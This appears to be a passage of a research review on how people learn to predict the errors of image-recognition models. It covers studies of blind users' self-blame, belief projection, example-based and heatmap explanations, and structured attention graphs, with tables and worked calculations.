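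Users do expect certain kinds of errors. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 106 people with visual impairments for *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*. Respondents reported problems with handwriting, currency, signs, cluttered scenes and poor lighting. The problems with handwriting and signs fit the diary study's finding that the model was especially unreliable with text.

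When an answer is wrong, however, blind users often blame their own photography, which Sakib and colleagues call self-blame bias. One participant summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". Users are sometimes right, since blurred or badly framed photos make errors more likely. But someone who always blames the photo will never learn that the model also misreads good ones. Sakib and colleagues did not examine the photos, so they can't say how often users were right to blame themselves.

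Apps could help by warning users about poor photos and uncertain answers, but most offer little such support, according to *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025). Some of Alharbi's participants thought confidence ratings would let them dismiss doubtful answers quickly, while others expected the extra information to interrupt what they were doing.

### Comparing users' theories with measured errors

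In a field study, *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that highlights 21 kinds of outdoor object in the live camera picture. Participants used it for about a week, on five to 12 days each. They could see enough to compare the highlights with the street, and all of them noticed errors. The researchers had also tested the model on 2,000 street photos, so some of the participants' beliefs about it can be checked.

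| Object | Share of objects the model missed | Share of its highlights that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 17% | 16% |
| Pedestrian | 25% | 24% |
| Bench | 68% | 46% |
| Sewer drain | 70% | 40% |
| Crosswalk | 79% | 28% |

Participants' experience broadly matched these results. They found the app consistent on vehicles and pedestrians but less reliable on pavements and crosswalks, especially in rain or in the shadows of trees. They also noticed failures that the table doesn't show. One participant found that the app recognised an upright bicycle but not one that had fallen over.

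Their theories about what caused the errors were less reliable. Two participants thought the app recognised objects better when they selected fewer kinds to highlight. This is probably wrong, because Wu and colleagues describe the model as processing each frame before the app draws the selected highlights. Selecting fewer kinds would still put fewer errors on the screen, which could make the theory seem true. Another participant found the app more accurate after she replaced solid highlights with outlines. This changed only the display, though outlines may have made it easier to see what the model had found. One participant thought the app worked better when she held the phone still, which is plausible. To protect privacy, the researchers did not record the camera pictures, so they could not check the cause of individual errors.

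Two participants could not find any consistent explanation, so they trusted the app less. One was puzzled that it highlighted a drink bottle as a pole but ignored a nearby bench. The second error was unsurprising, because the model missed about two-thirds of benches in the tests. Knowing that would have helped her predict the app's behavior more than a theory about how she held the phone.

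## Experiments on learning to predict a model from practice and examples

People who use a vision app on their own photos only occasionally find out that an answer was wrong, which makes it hard to learn from experience. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants to predict the model's answers, reveal what the model actually answered after each prediction, and count how many predictions are correct. They can also show participants selected example images and measure whether these improve their predictions.

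### Practice with feedback alone

Bos, Glasgow and colleagues (2019), in *Mental models of AI-based systems*, had people predict the results of an image classifier. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that people did not learn to predict the classifier's performance over several trials. They also tended to credit it with features of their own eyesight and perception.

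Mueller calls this tendency cognitive anthropomorphism, the expectation that an AI's intelligence will be like human intelligence. In 2020, he compared research on how people categorise things with the behaviour of several image classifiers. People recognise an object when it is rotated, drawn in outline or set against an unusual background, apparently because they work out its three-dimensional shape. Any of these changes can make a classifier misidentify the object. People can also learn a new category from a handful of examples, while a classifier needs many and may still fail on a photo from its own training set. Someone who assumes that a classifier sees as people do has no reason to expect it to label a suitcase a forklift when they turn the suitcase sideways. Newer models may differ less from people.

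In the follow-up, Glasgow and colleagues asked 149 people online to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as baseball. Two-thirds of them had no experience with image classifiers. Most of the non-baseball pictures showed other sports. The classifier used a network pretrained on ImageNet to turn each picture into 4,096 numbers, and a second program used those numbers to label the picture as baseball or not.

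Participants saw 60 pictures in three blocks of 20. For each picture, they gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then saw the classifier's actual label. The classifier was more than 90% accurate overall, but the researchers chose pictures so that it was right on 14 of the 20 in each block. Someone who always predicted that the classifier would be correct would therefore score 14 per block, which was the baseline. From the second block on, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours, the pictures most similar to it according to the classifier's network.

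| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Neighbours from block 2 on | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always-correct baseline | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People who saw only the picture never reached the baseline. With two possible labels, a person's score is 14, plus the errors they foresee, minus the correct answers they doubt. In the last block, the correct answers these participants doubted outnumbered the errors they foresaw by 1.2 on average, so they would have scored higher by always predicting the label they would have chosen themselves.

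Feedback may have taught participants how often the classifier fails but not on which pictures. Someone who knows it gets six of 20 pictures wrong, and guesses at random which six, would score 11.6 out of 20 on average (14 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.3). Participants scored somewhat higher.

It is also doubtful that the participants improved with practice. Their scores rose after the first block, but everyone began with the same 20 pictures, which may have been harder than the later ones. The average then fell from 13.4 in the second block to 12.8 in the third. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain that drop, because the researchers varied the order of those two blocks.

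### Showing pictures that the model treats as similar

Seeing neighbours helped. Both groups made predictions about the same pictures, and in the last block the group that saw neighbours scored 1.5 points higher. It is less clear whether that group beat the baseline of 14. If the two groups were about equal in size, the published test result implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 for each average, so the group's average of 14.3 could be above 14 by chance.

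To find the neighbours, Glasgow and colleagues compressed the 4,096 numbers into positions on a flat map and took the four closest pictures. Participants predicted better when more of the neighbours belonged to the class that the classifier chose. They were evidently using a rule such as "if most of these are baseball, the answer will be baseball". The rule makes sense because the classifier's choice is also based on those 4,096 numbers, but a person can apply it without knowing what the numbers represent. The neighbours also stayed on the screen during the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants could have predicted new pictures without them.

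One of the better predictors commented that the field and the players' uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves. Poor predictors struggled to find any pattern, and one said that the only thing to change during the experiment was "my confusion". Glasgow and colleagues do not report checking whether uniforms mattered to the classifier.

Unexpectedly, people who saw the neighbours got worse at labelling the pictures themselves. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, only 56% of the people with neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those without. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the pictures as the classifier did. Participants may also have mixed up the two questions, since they gave their own label just before predicting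 the classifier's.

A fall of about six percentage points means roughly one extra mistake in 20 pictures. This is a real drawback for a tool that helps people test a model. A user who sees four baseball pictures beneath a photo of another sport may not notice that the label "baseball" is wrong.

### Expecting the model to see what a person sees

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) directly studied this kind of expectation, called belief projection, in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Psychologists have long known that people also project their beliefs onto other people when predicting them.

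The model was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier. In each of 150 trials, participants saw a photo and two labels, and chose the one they thought "the robot" would give. The model classified 50 of the photos correctly, and for these the other label was one it often confused with the correct one. It misclassified the other 100, such as a photo of a barn that it labelled "flagpole", and for these participants chose between the true label and the model's wrong one. Participants never learned whether their predictions were correct, so the experiment tested what they expected and what explanations added, without any practice effect.

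The experiment had 15 groups. The table combines two groups that saw helpful examples and heatmaps and differed only in how the heatmaps were drawn. It compares them with the group that saw no explanations and with two imaginary participants.

| | Fidelity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows every true label and always projects | 33% | 100% | 0% |
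| 76 participants without explanations | 49.8% | 85.3% | 32.5% |
| 66 participants with helpful examples and heatmaps | 55.0% | 78.9% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, participants predicted the model's answers only as accurately as chance overall, but they predicted most of its correct answers and missed two-thirds of its errors, as expected under belief projection. Seven other people had rated how well they could tell each pair of categories apart, as a measure of familiarity. The more familiar the pair, the better participants predicted the model's correct answers and the worse they predicted its errors. This is better evidence for belief projection, because a general habit of trusting the model would not produce an effect of familiarity.

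Some participants may also have just named the object without thinking about the robot, which would produce the same answers as projecting their own judgment onto it. The experiment took about 15 minutes, or six seconds a photo, and nobody corrected their answers.

### How Bayesian Teaching selects examples

Yang and colleagues tried to counter belief projection with Bayesian Teaching, which treats an explanation as a lesson and picks the examples that would lead a simulated learner to the model's answer. For the barn photo, the examples were two training photos of flagpoles and two of barns.

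The simulated learner compares how well the new photo fits with each pair. Let $s_1$ be its fit with the two examples of the label that the model gave, and $s_2$ its fit with the two examples of the other label. The learner's probability for the model's label is

$$q = \frac{s_1}{s_1 + s_2}$$

The fit measures how probable the new photo is as another member of the two examples' category, using ResNet-50's image features. If the fit is 0.06 with a pair of flagpoles and 0.01 with a pair of barns, the learner gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.06/0.07, or 86%.

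The program draws 1,000 random pairs from each category, which gives a million possible sets of four photos. The full Bayesian Teaching method selects each set with probability proportional to $q$. Yang and colleagues simplified this for the experiment by calling a set "helpful" if the learner's probability for the model's answer was above 80%. Other participants received "random" sets, whose probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The heatmaps applied the same logic to pixels, marking the parts of a photo that would lead to a given label when the rest was hidden.

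Compared with no explanation, the full package raised specificity by 11.4 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 6.4. Across all the groups, heatmaps helped people foresee errors but made them doubt more of the model's correct answers. Examples overall made no significant difference. Helpful examples did better than random ones, but only on photos that the model got right, especially those from unfamiliar categories. This makes sense, because four photos can show someone who can't tell two breeds of terrier apart what each breed looks like. The examples rarely helped people predict errors, which required convincing someone looking at a barn that the model would label the photo a flagpole.

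The explanations may also have revealed some answers. The program had access to the model's label when it picked the helpful examples, and it drew the heatmap for that label. When the heatmap highlights the weathervane in the barn photo, a participant can guess "flagpole" from the heatmap alone. Participants took no later test without explanations, so the higher score doesn't show that they had learned anything they could apply to a new photo.

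### The same results with a more accurate model

Two-thirds of the test photos were errors, so the experiment rewarded doubt far more than ordinary use would. Fidelity for any other share of errors follows from the two rates. If $a$ is the model's accuracy, participants without explanations would score

$$0.853a + 0.325(1-a)$$

and those with examples and heatmaps would score

$$0.789a + 0.440(1-a)$$

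The calculation assumes that both groups would keep the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Model's accuracy | Without explanations | With examples and heatmaps | Always-correct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 61% | 50% |
| 64% | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| 80% | 75% | 72% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 75% | 90% |

The two groups have equal fidelity when the model's accuracy is about 64%. Above that, the explanations lower fidelity, because the extra correct answers that people doubt outnumber the extra errors they foresee. With a model that is 90% accurate, the explanations lower fidelity from about 80% to 75%, and both groups do worse than someone who always assumes the model is right.

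The assumption may well be wrong. Yang and colleagues paired each correct answer with a label that was easily confused with it, which probably made people doubt more correct answers than they would in everyday use. People might also doubt less if they saw that the model was usually right. But nothing in the experiment suggests that either change would affect only the group with explanations, so the trade-off would probably remain in some form.

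For 100 photos classified by a model with 90% accuracy, the explanations would help people catch about one more error but also lead them to doubt roughly six more correct answers. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the model's mistakes could do. Someone identifying mushrooms to eat should accept the extra doubts, but someone testing a toy that names household objects would probably find them a nuisance.

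### Fitting the examples to the person

Bayesian Teaching uses the same simulated learner for everyone, although people know different things. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing examples according to what a person already knows. For example, if a model sorts objects by both colour and shape, someone who looks only at colour needs examples that draw attention to shape.

I-CEE first extracts a set of concepts from the model's internal values. The user labels some images, and the program estimates from these labels how much the user relies on each concept, as a number between 0 and 1. It uses these estimates to simulate the user, then ranks the training photos by how much the simulated user's confidence in the model's label drops when the simulation takes the heatmap into account. The ranking is based on a finding from research on learning that people remember a correction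 better if they were confident in their mistake.

The study compared I-CEE with Bayesian Teaching in two groups of 50 people, using German road signs and four species of auklet, a small seabird. Participants studied 20 photos with the model's labels and heatmaps, then predicted its labels for 15 others. On road signs, the I-CEE group's predictions were 11.5% more accurate. On birds, the two groups scored about the same overall. For the six bird photos that the model got wrong, the I-CEE group predicted 46.3% of the labels correctly and the Bayesian Teaching group 40.3%, a difference of about a third of a photo per person. The I-CEE group must therefore have done slightly worse on the nine photos that the model got right. This is the same trade-off as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, though on a much smaller scale.

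The experiment did not really test tailoring to the individual. The researchers did not measure what participants knew. They had everyone first study two of the four classes, to make them think like a simulated user defined in advance, and showed everyone in the I-CEE group examples chosen for that user. A test of tailoring would also have to give some people examples chosen for someone else. Rong, Qian and colleagues did this only with simulated users, for whom matched examples worked much better.

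The advantage on road signs may also have a simpler cause. According to the paper, the examples from Bayesian Teaching highlighted the important features of only two of the four signs. People who see useful examples of all four will predict all four better, regardless of expertise. Because every participant saw examples, the study can't show how much either set improved predictions compared with seeing no examples.

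When participants described what the model used to recognise each bird, the I-CEE group agreed with one another more. For the rhinoceros auklet, about 68% of them named the head. The paper takes this agreement as a sign of better understanding, but people can agree on a wrong answer, especially if they have all seen the same 20 heatmaps.

### Which error patterns people can learn

Part of the difficulty may lie in the models rather than the people. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) investigated which error boundaries people can learn from feedback, using a game in which the researchers controlled exactly when an AI failed.

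In the game, an AI called Marvin judges whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The player either accepts Marvin's answer or presses a button to get the right one. The player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for pressing the button. The rule for defects is random, so players can't learn to spot defects themselves and can make money only by learning when Marvin fails, for example on small circles. This design removes belief projection, since players have no judgement of their own to project.

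On average, players learned. One player, for example, first noticed that Marvin failed on small red circles and overrode its answers there, but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. After several losses she began to override those too, but then accepted an answer on a small red circle. She acted as if she knew that all small circles were a problem only after about 45 rounds.

Bansal and colleagues then varied the error pattern. Players earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

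The consistency of Marvin's errors mattered even more. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time when Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, whether on 70%, 85% or all of them. The share stayed close to 50% when it failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't.

The payments may have exaggerated this last result. Outside the pattern, accepting an answer that is right 85% of the time earns 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never fails there. A player who had learned the pattern could still have decided that one cent was not worth the risk. Each condition had only 25 players. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, so the results describe people who did fairly well.

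Photo classifiers are much closer to the hard version of the game. They sometimes fail in good conditions and succeed in bad ones, and a photo has far more features than a coloured shape. Suppose a classifier errs on 30% of photos taken in dim light and 10% of those taken in bright light. A user who tests it on ten of each has about a one in five chance of seeing no more errors in the dim photos than in the bright ones. In that case, a sensible test would give the user no support for the correct idea that the classifier does worse in dim light.

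Errors can also look random because people can't see what the model responds to. Two photos that look alike to a person may have very different features in the model, so it labels only one of them correctly. Bansal and colleagues call this a representation mismatch. This mismatch would explain why the neighbours of the baseball pictures helped when feedback alone did not, since they revealed a similarity that people could not see in the picture itself.

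Bansal and colleagues advise developers choosing between models to consider how easily people can learn a model's errors, as well as how many it makes. They also cite their earlier experiment in which an update made an AI more accurate but introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust it, so its users did worse. Replacing an app's vision model can likewise undo what its users have learned.

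### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have tested parts of these findings with other tasks and newer models, rather than repeating them with photo classifiers.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined practice with explanations. It asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would label a line chart A or B. Highlighting on each chart showed which part the AI had used. Participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and 20 test trials without it. The charts meant nothing to them, so they could not succeed by assuming the AI would judge the charts as they did.

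Even when the highlighting was completely accurate, only some participants predicted well above chance, so removing belief projection doesn't make a model easy to learn. Fewer people worked out the rule when the highlighting overlapped with the right part of the chart by only 70% or 55%. Some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, so a good prediction score doesn't guarantee a correct theory. The highlighting stayed visible during the test, as the neighbours did in the baseball experiment.

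Belief projection also occurs with language models. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people made choices and predicted what a chat model would choose. They projected their own choices onto the AI about as strongly as onto other people, but predicted other people much more accurately. Projection is a reasonable way to predict someone similar to oneself, but it leads to larger errors when predicting a machine.

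How hard a task is for humans may also affect what people conclude from feedback. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that it is bad overall, and its success on a hard one as strong evidence that it is good. A designer who sees a classifier mislabel a mug might therefore expect it to be bad at telling dog breeds apart, though one failure on an easy object doesn't imply that.

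A newer experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), did not find the behaviour one would expect from this. It had 577 people use an AI that draws diagrams and made the AI fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of either easier or harder tasks. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce their use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux, by contrast, found that distorted beliefs can also lead to poor choices about whether to adopt an AI, so the effect on use may depend on the setting. Anthis and colleagues leave open whether people can learn uneven patterns of errors when the patterns are simple enough.

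Researchers can also describe a model's weaknesses to people instead of leaving people to discover them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues did this with some success for an image model. People who had the model's help classified images more accurately after learning where it tended to fail. The same approach did not help people who answered exam questions with a language model.

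Stringham and colleagues suspected that the second result was partly due to measuring the combined accuracy of person and model. A person may know that the model will get a question wrong and still not know the answer, so the combined accuracy doesn't improve. When they instead scored whether people could anticipate the model's errors, teaching had a positive effect. This supports testing people's understanding of a model by having them predict its behavior.

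Their analysis also shows how much such teaching could achieve. For each group of similar questions, they calculate its coverage (its share of all the model's errors) and its error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones). They consider a group worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of the questions wrong. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%, so even someone who learned that weakness perfectly would get no warning of most of its errors.

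A pattern can be worth teaching even if it lowers a user's fidelity. Predicting an error for every answer in a group raises fidelity only if the model is wrong there more often than it is right, meaning an error ratio above 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the user mislabels two correct answers for each error they predict correctly. A warning like "often wrong on photos taken from above" can therefore help users decide when to check an answer, even if "it will be right" remains the better prediction for each photo.

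## Experiments on predicting a model after seeing heatmaps

In several of the experiments with examples, the explanation stayed on the screen while people predicted the model's output. In a stricter test, people see heatmaps for some photos and then predict the model's output for other photos shown without heatmaps.

### Cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave this test to 64 people with a technical background, some of whom may have known machine learning. The classifier was VGG16, a network from 2014 that the researchers had adapted to recognise 20 kinds of object. It could give one photo several labels, such as "horse" and "train". They left it less accurate than the best models so that it would have weaknesses to discover.

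Participants saw 14 test photos. For seven, they predicted whether the classifier would report a cat, and for the other seven, whether it would report a horse. With each test photo they saw 12 similar training photos and the classifier's results for them. The classifier had correctly reported the animal in six of these, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half of the participants saw a relevance heatmap beside each example. Half of those with heatmaps and half of those without saw a bar chart of the classifier's ten highest scores. Participants earned a 50 pence bonus for each correct prediction.

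People who saw heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who didn't (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photo in 14. The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither aid made people more confident in their predictions.

Both scores are low compared with what simple rules would achieve. As mentioned earlier, people in this experiment expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Someone who always predicted a mistake would therefore have scored 57.1%, more than the group without heatmaps. Someone who always predicted that the classifier would report the animal would have scored 71.4%, more than either group, because it did so in ten of the 14 test photos, six times correctly and four times wrongly. Participants might have guessed this rule from the examples, since the classifier had reported the animal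 in nine of every 12.

The paper gives two different sets of figures for how often participants predicted the classifier's errors. The results section gives 46.9% for false reports and 36.7% for misses, while the conclusion has 49.2% and 43.8% and doesn't explain the difference. The lower figures match the average score of all 64 participants, and the higher ones would fit the heatmap group alone. If this interpretation is right, the rest of the table can be calculated from the two sets.

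| Classifier's result | Test photos | All participants | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the animal correctly | 6 | 79.4% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 46.9% | 49.2% | 44.6% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 36.7% | 43.8% | 29.6% |
| All | 14 | 57.9% | 60.7% | 55.1% |

On this reading, heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's errors, especially missed animals, but not its correct answers. The gain on missed animals would be surprising, because the heatmaps for those photos highlighted very little. Alqaraawi and colleagues also warn against comparing the types of result, because they did not fully balance the order of the photos and included no photos in which the classifier correctly reported no animal.

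The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people believed. For each test photo, participants listed two or three features they thought the classifier responded to. Parts of the object and its equipment, such as legs, fur or a saddle, made up 54.6% of the features people named without heatmaps and 83.9% with them. People without heatmaps more often named general properties such as colour and background.

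Nobody checked whether the classifier relied on legs, so the new beliefs may have been no truer than the old ones. A heatmap can't mark blur, low contrast or dim light, because these are properties of the whole photo, and people who concentrate on the highlighted parts may overlook them. To predict the classifier's output, even someone with a true belief about legs would also need to know how much legs affect the output and what happens when the grass hides them but the tail is visible.

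### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues found across three tasks that how much heatmaps help depends heavily on what there is to discover about the model. They recruited 1,150 people online, and about 240 in each task passed the checks for attention and understanding. Unlike Alqaraawi's participants, these people did not need a technical background.

The husky and wolf task comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who in 2016 trained a classifier on a biased set of photos so that it told the animals apart by the background. They asked people, before and after showing them explanations, whether they trusted the classifier. Colin and colleagues used the same kind of network, InceptionV1, but asked people to predict its output. In the second task, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families that have no distinctive difference in shape, so people had to notice finer features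 such as veins and edges. The third task used photos of kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50, a network from 2015, often confused.

The table shows the share of correct predictions in each of the three rounds. A utility score of 1 means heatmaps made no difference.

| Task | No heatmaps | Grad-CAM heatmaps | Utility of Grad-CAM | Range for six heatmap methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 55.7%, 66.2%, 62.9% | 77.6%, 85.7%, 84.1% | 1.34 | 1.06–1.34 |
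| Leaves | 70.1%, 76.8%, 78.6% | 81.9%, 83.5%, 82.4% | 1.10 | 1.05–1.13 |
| Foxes | 58.8%, 62.2%, 58.8% | 54.4%, 52.5%, 54.1% | 0.90 | 0.90–1.00 |

The score of 1.34 is the average of the ratios from the three rounds:

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7}+\frac{85.7}{66.2}+\frac{84.1}{62.9}\right)=\frac{1.39+1.29+1.34}{3}=1.34$$

In the fox task, no method scored above 1.00. Grad-CAM scored 0.90, but the groups did not differ significantly, so this doesn't show that heatmaps did harm. Each percentage is based on only about 210 predictions, with about 30 people per group and seven test photos per round. Still, the fox results do rule out a benefit as large as the one in the husky task, where Grad-CAM raised scores by about 20 percentage points.

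The best method also changed with the task. Plain gradient heatmaps, which mark the individual pixels with the most influence, were among the worst for huskies and the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that these maps break up a large area such as snow into scattered specks but work well for thin veins. Grad-CAM's coarse squares show large areas well but thin veins poorly. An app designer therefore can't expect one heatmap method to suit everything that users photograph.

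### What makes a heatmap useful

The husky classifier's shortcut was easy to find because one rule, based on snow, covered every photo. The snow was a large area that people can see and name, and each new heatmap highlighted it again. Someone who has noticed the snow can predict both the classifier's errors and its correct answers without knowing anything about dogs.

The fox classifier's mistakes probably had no single cause of this kind. One fox might have faced away from the camera, and another might have had unusually pale fur. If the heatmap covers the head in both photos, it looks much like the heatmap for a correct answer, and a person who studies five such photos learns no rule to apply to the next one.

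Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why heatmaps fail, including inaccuracy and visual complexity. They measured each heatmap's accuracy by removing the pixels it highlighted and recording how far the classifier's score fell. Heatmaps that were more accurate by this measure were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful. The researchers estimated visual complexity from how small a file each heatmap could be compressed into. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on huskies, but complexity did not explain the failure on foxes.

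The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. An automated measure of visual similarity gave high values for the foxes with every heatmap method. This fits the idea that a heatmap shows where a model finds its evidence but not what the evidence is. A viewer who knows where to look can easily tell snow from grass, but may not be able to identify how two fox ears differ. Support for this explanation is limited because it comes from three tasks that also differed in their networks and subjects, and any of those differences could have contributed to the results.

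Fel, who worked on these experiments, considers two remedies in his thesis. Developers could add information about what the model detects in the highlighted regions, for example with concept scores, or train models to use the same regions people would.

Two newer experiments compared the accuracy of heatmaps with people's ability to use them. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested 166 graduates in information and communication technology on ResNet-50. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photos with heatmaps, estimated ResNet-50's accuracy for that class, and predicted which of six other photos it would classify correctly. Each participant saw one of three kinds of heatmap.

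People who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps predicted about 37% of the results wrongly, and the other two groups did two or three percentage points worse. The Grad-CAM group's estimates of accuracy were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 and 21 points in the other groups. A different heatmap method scored best on most of the seven mathematical measures. For several of those measures, better values went with worse estimates by people.

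Every group saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the heatmaps helped. If the classifier was right on more than 63% of the test photos, participants would have scored higher by always predicting success. It probably was if the photos were typical, since even the smaller MobileNet is right on 70.6% of ImageNet photos. Yet after two practice rounds, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood how to use heatmaps to evaluate a classifier.

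Baer and colleagues varied the accuracy of the highlighting on their line charts while keeping its look the same. People correctly predicted 69% of the simulated AI's answers when the highlighting was fully correct, 62.5% when it overlapped with the right part of the chart by 85%, 54.4% at 70% overlap, and 52.5% at 55% overlap. Guessing would give 50%. Large errors in a heatmap therefore do make the AI harder to predict. The methods that Colin and colleagues compared also differed in sharpness and clutter, which may have hidden such an effect.

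Fully correct highlighting showed which place mattered but not that the AI checked for a peak or a valley there, and only 14 of the 51 people who saw it named that rule. People's feeling that they understood the AI was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. With the two least accurate kinds of highlighting, around 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their groups predicted little better than chance.

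### Comparing a heatmap with one's own

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes an account of how people interpret a heatmap. People first expect the model to give the label they would give (belief projection). They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the match for a label, the more they believe the model chose it.

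For two labels, $a$ and $b$, the theory reduces to

$$\frac{P(a \mid \text{heatmap})}{P(b \mid \text{heatmap})}=\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}\times\exp\big[\lambda(s_a-s_b)\big]$$

Here $P(a)$ is the probability that people predict label $a$ without a heatmap, and $s_a$ is the similarity between the heatmap and the region people would mark for $a$. The similarity is 0 if the two don't overlap and 1 if they have the same pattern. The researchers fitted $\lambda$ to the data, and it sets how strongly people react to a difference in similarity.

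Suppose 80% of people expect the label "toaster" for a photo and 20% expect "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.3 to the region they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would mark for a quill, and $\lambda$ is 5. The odds of "quill" start at 0.25, and the heatmap multiplies them by exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12. This raises the odds to about 3, so around 75% of people should now predict "quill".

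To test the theory, the researchers used 89 photos, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. One group of 41 people chose between two labels without a heatmap, and another 46 people chose with one. Separate groups marked the regions they considered important for each label. The theory's predictions for individual photos correlated strongly with people's answers (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

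That correlation makes the theory look more powerful than it is, because the formula starts from the answers of people who saw no heatmap, and these already vary greatly between photos. Adding the comparison with people's drawings significantly improved the predictions, but the researchers don't report how high the correlation would be without it.

Without heatmaps, people expected the model to be right in 73% of cases. Heatmaps raised fidelity by about 14 percentage points on the model's errors and lowered it by about three on its correct answers. On 33 of the 89 photos, people predicted the model's answer less accurately with the heatmap than without it. According to the theory, this happens when the heatmap looks more like the region people would mark for the other label than the region they would mark for the model's label.

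If these effects stayed the same for other models, heatmaps would stop improving overall fidelity once the model's accuracy passed about 82% (14/17). In the 2021 experiment on Bayesian Teaching, the same threshold was about 64%. Both figures are rough, and the three-point loss here could be due to chance, but both imply that heatmaps help most when a model is often wrong. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found a similar pattern. Heatmaps often had no effect or made people do worse. When the task was to predict or assess the model, any benefit was usually limited to cases where the model was wrong.

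The formula could also explain the result on foxes. People would mark almost the same region for "kit fox" as for "red fox", so $s_a$ and $s_b$ would be nearly equal. The exponential would then be close to 1, and the heatmap would barely change people's beliefs.

The theory doesn't explain the success with huskies, though. A heatmap on the snow matches neither the region people would mark for a husky nor the one they would mark for a wolf, so by the theory it should hardly change their prediction. Participants must have learned the rule by comparing several photos and outputs, but the theory covers only how people work out an answer from a single heatmap, not how they learn the model's behavior.

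### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photo

People using a model may also want to know whether it would still recognise an object that was partly blocked from view. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of counterfactual prediction with structured attention graphs, the diagrams from Li's group mentioned in a previous section.

To make each diagram, a program divides the photo into 49 squares and selects up to three small groups of squares that overlap as little as possible. Each group is enough on its own to keep the network confident. Below each group, the diagram shows how the confidence changes as the program removes squares one at a time, until it falls below 40%.

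The diagram can show relationships that a single heatmap can't. Suppose a network recognises a goldfinch either from its head alone or from its wing and tail together. A heatmap gives each part one value, so it can't show that the wing is enough only if the tail is also visible. The diagram would show the head as one starting point and the wing with the tail as another, and removing either part from the second would immediately lower the network's confidence.

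Sixty engineering students each answered ten questions about VGGNet, the family of networks that includes VGG16. Each question showed two partly covered versions of a photo, and the student predicted which one the network would more confidently give the photo's original label. They answered first without an explanation and then with one.

| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
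| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |
| Guessing | 5 |

Students with the graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while students with heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

Part of the advantage may come from students looking up answers, because clicking on one of the two versions highlighted the parts of the graph that shared squares with it. Another 40 students tried reduced graphs. Without the click function, scores were lower but still significantly better than with heatmaps, so the function doesn't explain the whole gain.

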